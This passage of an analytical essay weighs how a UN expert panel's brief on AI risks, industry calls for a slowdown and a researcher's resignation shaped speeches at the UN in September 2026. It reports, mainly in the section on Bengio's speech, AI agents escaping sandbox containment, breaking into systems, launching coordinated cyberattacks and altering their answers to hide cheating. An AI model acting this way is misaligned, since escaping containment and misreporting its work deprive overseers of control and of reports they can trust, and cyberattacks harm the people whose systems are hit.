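The panel based its brief on much the same disclosures, so a minister and the panel could make similar points about the summer without influencing each other. Barrot, for example, could have based his remark about keeping control in step with capabilities on the news alone.

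Calls from the industry are the next most likely cause, and their effect on speakers is better documented than the brief's. Before speaking at the UN, Trump had replied online to the September essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Xinhua's report on Trump's speech mentions the industry leaders' call for a slowdown as background, but not the brief. Dar was responding to that call in his remark about pacing. A warning from a company that would lose sales by slowing down is more surprising than one from a scientific panel, so politicians had more reason to respond to it.

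Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September added to the pressure. He said the people building AI think it could kill everyone this decade, a claim simpler and more frightening than anything in the brief, and journalists were still asking about it that week. It is hard to tell how many governments he influenced.

Australia's disclosure on 23 September came too late to influence the first day's speeches. It may have affected later ones, since an agent in a government database concerns most ministers more directly than a break-in at a technology company. The Center on International Cooperation lists breaches of government systems, the calls to slow down and the panel's account of the break-in as background to the Council meeting, but does not say how much each contributed.

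None of this explains speeches about other aspects of AI. Congo's prime minister connected AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, and President Javier Milei of Argentina promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents. The rise in attention to AI since 2023 makes it likely that these governments would have mentioned it even if OpenAI's sandboxes had held, because it had become important to their economies.

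The brief probably had little effect on the week in New York. If the panel had released it in October instead, Altman and Delangue would still have had a break-in to discuss, Trump would still have rejected international control, and most of the 128 delegations would still have raised AI. Bengio's position at the Council might have changed the most.

### Bengio's speech and the meetings in 2027

Bengio, the panel's co-chair, was the first to speak, so Council members could learn what the panel had found without reading the brief. He told them that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, Stanciuc reports, all of which are among the brief's main findings. Reuters identified him as co-chair of a panel that the General Assembly had created, so his warning carried some of the panel's authority even though he did not mention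 the panel.

This was probably the brief's most important route to governments that week, but its influence is hard to separate from Bengio's. He had already explained most of the argument in a post ten days before the brief. The brief added the support of a panel of 40 experts from many countries. That may have made it harder for a sceptical ambassador to dismiss the account as one scientist's opinion or as marketing by the AI companies, though only the ambassadors could confirm this.

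The brief may have more influence through slower UN processes. The panel was due to hold its second in-person meeting in Barbados in November 2026, and it can use the brief's findings in its next annual report. Governments will receive that report at the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact.

By then the brief's facts will be almost a year old, and AI companies may have changed how they test agents. Guterres, who has promoted the panel more than any other UN leader, leaves office on 31 December. His successor may care less about AI, but could also find the panel a convenient source of evidence.

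The history of climate science suggests that a report can fail to win endorsement at the UN and still change national policy. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on warming of 1.5°C, although governments had asked for the report three years earlier. Britain had already asked its climate advisers what the report meant for its targets. In June 2019, less than nine months after the report came out, Britain made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal requirement.

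The AI panel's brief could have a similar effect if a national regulator used it to write rules for testing agents. That would be easier to trace than influence on speeches, because regulators usually explain their reasons and list their evidence. But Britain's climate advisers were legally required to advise on targets, and few countries have an equivalent body for AI. The panel's findings may therefore change nothing in a country until someone inside its government argues for them.
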